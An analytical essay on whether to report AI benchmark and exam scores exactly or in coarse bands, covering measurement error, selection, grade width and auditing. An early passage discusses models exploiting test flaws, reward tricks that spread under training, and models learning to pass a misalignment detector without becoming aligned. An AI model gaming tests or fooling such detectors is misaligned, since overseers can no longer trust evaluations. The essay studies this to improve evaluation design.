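A developer can keep a score out of training and use it only to choose among finished models. Picking one of N models uses at most log₂(N) bits of information from the test, because that many binary digits are enough to identify the winner. For 150 models, this is about 7.2 bits. A pass/fail reward used during training can provide up to one bit per attempt. Singh and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B made 584 updates with 64 attempts each, so the rewards could have provided up to about 37,000 bits.

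Using so few bits limits how much luck can inflate the winner's score. If the test has 10,000 items and nobody used it in training the 150 models, the history-counting formula for leaderboards limits the error to 2.1 percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure. But using few bits doesn't limit the harm from a test that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose 1% of models exploit a flaw and get perfect scores, while no other model does. The top scorer among 10 models then has about a 10% chance of being one of them, and the top scorer among 150 has about a 78% chance.

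A pass mark can help here. Suppose all the exploiters and 10% of the honest models pass, and the developer takes the first model that does. The chance of choosing an exploiter is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%,

however many models the developer has to try. The drawback is that the developer also stops looking for an honest model that is better than the first one to pass.

Training on the same pass mark is riskier because it repeats the selection every round. Suppose 1% of a model's replies use a trick that always passes, the other replies pass 10% of the time, and each round of training multiplies each group's share in proportion to its pass rate. The trick's share rises to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three.

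The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar argument about tests for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards models that fail and tries new methods until one passes, the final model has a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of methods produce an aligned model that passes (10% × 90%) and 9% produce a misaligned model that passes (90% × 10%). If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and the model can easily learn to do so without changing its goals, the chance probably stays near 10%.

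The 50% figure depends on the test and on how many methods work. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter points out that methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them helps less. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training already uses many measures related to alignment. It argues that some of these are more useful in training and others are better held back.

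### Tests of selection in practice

Choosing among a few versions of one model seems to make the scores only slightly less reliable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) saved a model at eight points during training and chose among these versions using half of a set of 100 prompts. Over 200 random splits, the chosen versions scored about as well on the other half as reported. Each choice used at most three bits of information from the scores, and the scores of versions from the same training run probably shared much of their random error.

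Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a much longer search. AI agents proposed training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each problem, the agents saw each method's results on three to five benchmarks but not the benchmark questions. The model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The chosen methods also did better in almost all of a set of simulated conversations not used to select them.

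The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark, which made it hard to win by exploiting a single test. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. Beating an untrained model is also a fairly low bar, because a method could lose much of its apparent gain and still pass.

The search also included a coarse measure. The evaluator rejected a method if it clearly reduced the model's general ability, but didn't penalize smaller losses. On a 500-question test with scores near 70%, each score has a margin of error of about four points. If "clearly" means that the ranges for the scores before and after don't overlap, a method could lower the score by almost eight points and still pass.

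Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found that selection by test score can fail badly. AI agents wrote programs to find patterns in DNA, guided by a small artificial test. In one run, the programs' accuracy on real data (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent optimized for the artificial test. Selection failed even without repeated feedback. When Smith took programs written in a single attempt and chose the one with the highest artificial score, larger pools led to worse results on real data.

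The difference between these results may come from the tests. Smith's agents had one artificial test with 15 cases, while the alignment agents had to improve on several benchmarks from different sources. None of these studies compared choosing models by exact scores with choosing them by coarse ones. A researcher could do this with Smith's pools of programs by choosing at random among those above a cut-off on the artificial test, then checking whether the chosen programs' accuracy on real data still falls as the pool grows.

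## Calculating the resolution lost

Coarsening a score costs little when it removes only differences that the test couldn't measure reliably. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, for example, luck had already decided most of the order at the top. An evaluator can estimate the cost in advance in four steps:

1. Name the decision that the score will inform.
2. Find the smallest difference in quality that would change the decision.
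3. Estimate the measurement error, which is how far luck typically moves a score.
4. Choose a band width and work out which important differences it would hide.

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers' questions and would switch models for a gain of five points in accuracy, but not for less. The leading models get about 80% on a test of 1,000 independent items. The measurement error, or standard error, of such a score is

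√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 points. Bands add an error of their own, because a reader who sees only the band has to guess where in it a model falls. If the reader guesses the midpoint and scores are evenly spread, the typical total error is

√(s² + w²/12),

where s is the standard error and w is the width of the band. Two scores that are d points apart fall in the same band with probability 1 − d/w, or never if d is at least w.

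| Reporting | Typical error | Test length that gives the same error with exact scores | Models in the wrong band | One-point gaps hidden | Five-point gaps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1.3 points | 1,000 items | – | 0% | 0% |
| 2-point bands | 1.4 points | 830 items | 47% | 50% | 0% |
| 5-point bands | 1.9 points | 430 items | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 10-point bands | 3.2 points | 160 items | 10% | 90% | 50% |

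Five-point bands never hide a five-point gap, but they lose as much accuracy as discarding more than half the test items would. They also leave the company unsure about models in adjacent bands, which could be almost level or almost ten points apart. Two-point bands suit this decision better and lose only as much accuracy as discarding about a sixth of the items. They would still hide half of all one-point improvements, so an engineer who wants to keep every one needs the exact score.

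### Which differences a benchmark can show

A leaderboard that reports this test to one decimal place shows differences of a single item. If two models near 80% each answered a different set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference between them would be 1.3 × √2, or 1.8 points. At the usual 5% significance level, any gap under about 3.5 points could then be due to chance.

Models usually answer the same items, so a paired comparison can detect smaller differences. On a 1,000-item test, a new version of a model might get 30 items right that the old one got wrong, and 10 wrong that the old one got right, making it two points better. That difference is only 1.1 standard errors, so it would be unconvincing if we compared only the two averages. A paired comparison ignores the 960 items that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the versions were equally good, the other 40 items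 would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about 0.2% of the time.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. For most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar ability was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On the 1,000-item test, a paired comparison with that standard error lowers the smallest convincing gap from 3.5 points to 2.5.

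Part of the remaining error arises because models can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this variation typically caused more than twice as much error in a comparison as the choice of questions did. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the resulting error.

| Comparison on 1,000 items, scores near 80% | Standard error of the difference | Smallest convincing gap |
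|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Same items, typical pair of models | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Same items, ten answers to each | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Same items, two versions that differ on 4% of them | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

The third row assumes that varying answers cause exactly twice as much error as the choice of questions. A true gap of the size in the last column would pass the test only about half the time. To pass four times in five, a true gap has to be about 1.4 times as large.

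These figures also assume the items are independent and the grading is sound. If the 1,000 items were 250 questions with four wordings each, and a model got either all four wordings of each question right or all four wrong, the standard error of its score would double to 2.5 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all the wordings of a question as one unit when it estimates error.

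AI judges add error too, since results depend on the choice of judge and the wording of the instructions. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. An apparent error of 1.3 points would then be between 2.7 and 4.2. Better-designed grading, which averages over such choices, also narrowed the potential range of gaming on Chatbot Arena data by about 43%. An evaluator who can reduce error this way may not need bands to deal with luck.

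### How wide examiners make their grades

Examiners have long disagreed about how measurement error should affect the number of grades. Cresswell (1986), in *Examination grades*, describes two schools of thought. One bases the number on the reliability of the marks and usually recommends few grades, while the other tries to limit the information lost and recommends many more.

*Reporting scale scores at GCSE and A level* (Bramley, Vidal Rodeiro and Wilson, 2024) quotes Robert Ebel's 1969 argument for the second view. Ebel argued that a finer scale makes the reported grades more accurate, however inaccurate the marks are. The formula for total error supports this, because bands add their own error to the measurement error without reducing it.

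The argument for few grades is mainly about how people read them, because readers tend to take small differences too seriously. AQA's *Extending the Number of Grades on a Qualification* (2011), a paper from an English exam board, adds that people judge an exam partly by how often they disagree with its grades. More grades produce more disagreements, so an exam can lose credibility even if each error is smaller.

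One rule from the first school, proposed by Mitchelmore in 1981, is that students who take a second, equivalent exam should get within one grade of their first result at least 90% of the time. This requires bands about 1.6 standard errors wide, or 2.1 points on the 1,000-item benchmark. Bramley and colleagues applied the rule to 414 papers from OCR, another English exam board. The gap between the A and B boundaries was too narrow in 72% of the 200 papers for A levels, the exams that most English students take at 18.

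Whole qualifications did better because they combine several papers, so the errors partly cancel out. All 15 that Bramley and colleagues examined had wide enough grades. A-level biology, for example, reported seven grades, and the rule would have allowed 21.

However, the rule counts a result one grade off as a success. With bands of this width and normally distributed errors, only about 42% of students would get the same grade on both exams, and only 54% would get the grade matching their true score.

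When a band's width w is at least twice the standard error s, the share of candidates in the wrong band is about 0.8 × s/w. Doubling the width therefore halves the number of wrong grades but doubles the size of each error, a trade-off AQA also describes. Lengthening the exam avoids this trade-off, but doubling the number of independent items reduces the standard error only by a factor of √2, which supports about 41% more grades. AQA also notes that tired candidates may perform below their best on a long paper.

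### How much variance the bands keep

An evaluator whose scores serve many purposes may not be able to name one decision to measure the loss against. A more general measure is the share of the variance in scores that the bands keep. Cox (1957) studied how to group observations to retain as much information as possible, and recommended groupings for the normal distribution.

The calculation is simplest for two bands. Take scores with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split them at 0. The average score in the upper band is

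2 ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

where φ is the normal density. The average in the lower band is −0.80. If we replace every score with the average for its band, the variance of the new scores is (√(2/π))² = 2/π, or about 0.64. The original variance was 1, so two bands keep 64% of it.

*High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) gives the smallest possible loss for up to 16 bands. The loss is 36.3% with two bands, 19.0% with three, 11.8% with four and 8.0% with five.

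| Bands | Share of candidates in each band | Variance kept | Extra people a study needs | Pairs of candidates who tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% | 23% | 36% |
| 4 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% | 9% | 23% |

The fourth column applies when a researcher wants to know how strongly scores predict something else, such as earnings. A study that would require 1,000 people with exact scores requires 1,000/0.64, or about 1,570, with pass/fail results. This assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the researcher knows the average score in each band. Gelman and Park, in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, used a different method and got almost the same results, with an efficiency of 63% for two groups and 81% for a comparison of the top and bottom 27%. They recommend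 three groups over two, but only for explaining results to the public, not as a replacement for the exact data.

Real grades usually lose more than the table suggests, because evaluators rarely put cut-offs where they preserve the most information. If a share p of candidates pass and the cut-off is z standard deviations from the mean, a pass/fail result keeps

φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

of the variance. With the 93% pass rate of US MD students on Step 1 in 2025, and scores that follow a bell curve, that is only 28%, so a study would need 3.6 times as many doctors. The shape of the distribution matters too. Gelman and Park found that splitting at the middle kept 75% of the information in evenly spread scores, but only about half when there were many extreme ones.

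The variance in scores reflects luck as well as differences in quality. In the data that Bramley and colleagues used on GCSEs, the exams that English students take at 16, real differences between students accounted for an average of about 85% of the variance within a paper open to students of all abilities. Exact marks on such a paper would account for 85% of the variation in students' true scores, five bands for 78% (0.85 × 0.92), and two bands for 54%. All of these calculations assume a fixed group of candidates, so they leave out any information gained when coarser grades persuade more firms to apply.

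### Near misses and ties

Banding can keep most of the variance in scores and still cause serious losses for particular people. With five bands, the scores keep 92% of their variance, but two candidates chosen at random have a 23% chance of tying. If a university has 100 places and 500 applicants, about 53 are in the top band and 122 in the next. The university can admit everyone in the top band but then has to choose 47 from the second band by some other means.

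AQA points out that using another method, such as an interview, to choose between tied candidates makes selection less reliable if that method is less reliable than the exam. It can also improve selection, because an exam and a relevant interview together may predict success better than either does alone.

Measurement error also makes it partly arbitrary which side of a cut-off a student falls on. With ten-mark bands, a student with 70 gets a better grade than one with 69, although a different marker might have reversed their order.

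In *Marking consistency metrics*, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, measured how often this happens by comparing students' grades with "definitive" ones based on senior examiners' marks. About a quarter of grades differ from the definitive one, according to *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, a commentary from the British think tank HEPI. The formula above would give this rate if grades were about 3.2 standard errors wide.

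Accuracy again varies widely around the average. HEPI calculates that of every 100 students who take A levels in mathematics, further mathematics and physics, about 81 receive the right grade in all three. For English language, English literature and history, the figure is about 20. These figures imply that about 93% of individual grades are right in the first group and 58% in the second. Calling the other grades "wrong" may be too strong in essay subjects, where experienced examiners can reasonably disagree.

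The errors are rarely large. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that in every qualification Ofqual studied, students had over a 95% chance of getting a grade within one of the definitive grade. But a one-grade error can still deny a college place to a student who needs a 4 in GCSE English and is wrongly given a 3. Other students benefit from the opposite error.

Reporting the exact mark alongside the grade wouldn't change who gets the place if the college still requires a 4. But it would show the college that a student had missed the 4 by one mark, and the college could then look at other evidence.

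### Declines that go unseen

If a model starts at 84.5% and loses one point with each update, a leaderboard with five-point bands still lists it as "80–85" after four updates. The fifth update takes it to 79.5%, which moves it down to the "75–80" band. Users get no warning before that drop, and engineers have to search five updates for the cause instead of one.

Safety grades can hide larger changes. In the AILuminate example, a chatbot rated "Good" could triple its violating responses from 60 to 180 and keep the same grade, so anyone who relied on the grade to monitor the chatbot would miss the increase.

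Showing that a model hasn't become worse is harder than showing that it has. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a design in which the researcher decides in advance the largest change that counts as negligible, then compares results on the same questions before and after. The researcher also compares two samples from an unchanged model, to check that the method doesn't report a change where there is none. An evaluator couldn't run such a test from the published grades, but could run it privately and publish only whether the model stayed within the limit.

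### Who gains from letter grades

Coarse grades can also change how students perform on later tests. *What is Best for Students, Numerical Scores or Letter Grades?* (Micha, Sekar and Shah, 2024) models students who compare each result with the score they expect of themselves. A better result motivates them and a worse one demotivates them, in proportion to the difference. The model treats a letter grade as the midpoint of its band.

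If each point of disappointment lowers a student's expected score on the next test by half a point, a student who expects 85 and gets 81 would lose two points after seeing the exact score. A letter grade covering 80–90 would cause no loss, because its midpoint is the 85 the student expected. A student who expects 91 and gets 89 would lose one point after seeing the exact score but three after seeing the letter grade. Letter grades therefore tend to help students near the bottom of a band and hurt those near the top.

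For two tests in a row, Micha and colleagues show that the average change in performance is

(α_m − α_d)/2 × average of |q − B|,

where q is the score a student expects, B is the grade as a number, and α_m and α_d are the strengths of motivation and demotivation. The formula requires the distribution of students and scores to be symmetric. Under some further conditions, such as small random errors in the scores, letter grades are on average further from what students expect than exact scores are. Letter grades then amplify whichever effect is stronger. Micha and colleagues expect demotivation to be stronger, since bad events generally affect people more than good ones, and that favors exact scores.

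More tests can reverse the result. The researchers simulated 5,000 students with an average of 65, under exact scores and under scales of 4 to 20 grades. When demotivation was the stronger effect, exact scores were better with two tests, but letter grades were better by the sixth. With four tests, exact scores were better whichever effect was stronger. Under exact scores, the students' average fell by the same amount after each test. Broad letter grades stopped the decline because students' expectations moved toward the midpoint of a band, which left them little reason to feel disappointed.

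These results come from a model, not from observing students. The model leaves out rank, planned effort and gaming, so it can't show whether letter grades would motivate a real class. But it does show that a school can't infer the effect of weekly grades from the effect of a single midterm.

### Recovering the detail

An evaluator can recover some of the lost resolution by combining several coarse scores. Reporting a score in ten-mark bands introduces a typical rounding error of 2.9 marks. Averaging four papers reported this way reduces the error to about 1.4 marks, as long as a student's positions within the four bands are unrelated.

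Adding coarse scores together can still put people in the wrong order. If each ten-mark band is worth one point, a student who gets 69 on all four papers has a total of 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24. Another student with 70, 70, 70 and 60 gets 27, despite having six fewer marks overall. Cresswell (1988), in *Combining grades from different assessments*, concludes that an overall grade is reliable enough only if each component has at least as many grades as the final result, and preferably more.

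Combining bands also creates more cut-offs to game. The student with four scores of 69 could gain four points from four extra marks, while a student with four scores of 61 would need 36. Publishing only the total denies developers the extra feedback they would get from separate results, but still rewards them for crossing each cut-off.

Another option is to give exact scores only to auditors. Wang urges leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can measure the error. An evaluator worried about gaming could give this data to a few auditors and publish only the bands. The auditors could then look for bunching, make paired comparisons and notice small declines.

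But whatever the auditors publish also gives developers feedback. Suppose the auditors answer 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one version of a model is better than another, and a developer adapts its model after each answer. The history-counting formula then limits overfitting to about 3 points on a test with 10,000 items and about 9 points on one with 1,000. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of questions in advance. A developer who hires an auditor and receives informal advice may learn much more. And if a customer or regulator starts basing decisions on the auditors' exact scores, developers will again benefit from every extra point.

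The evaluator can also release the exact scores once the decision is final, so that students can find out how close they came and researchers can get the full data. This works only if no later decision about the students depends on the exact scores. If students know that employers will ask for their marks, they have a reason to inflate them. A student would buy the $50 booklet of exam tricks if future employers paid more than $12.50 for each of the four marks it adds, even if the scholarship depended only on a pass.

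The evaluator should also retire the items before releasing the scores, so that developers don't get another round of feedback. To keep old scores from being used as credentials, it can give researchers the data without names, but then students wouldn't learn their own marks. Removing names may not be enough in a small field, because if only one AI developer submitted a model in March, anyone can tell whose score it is.
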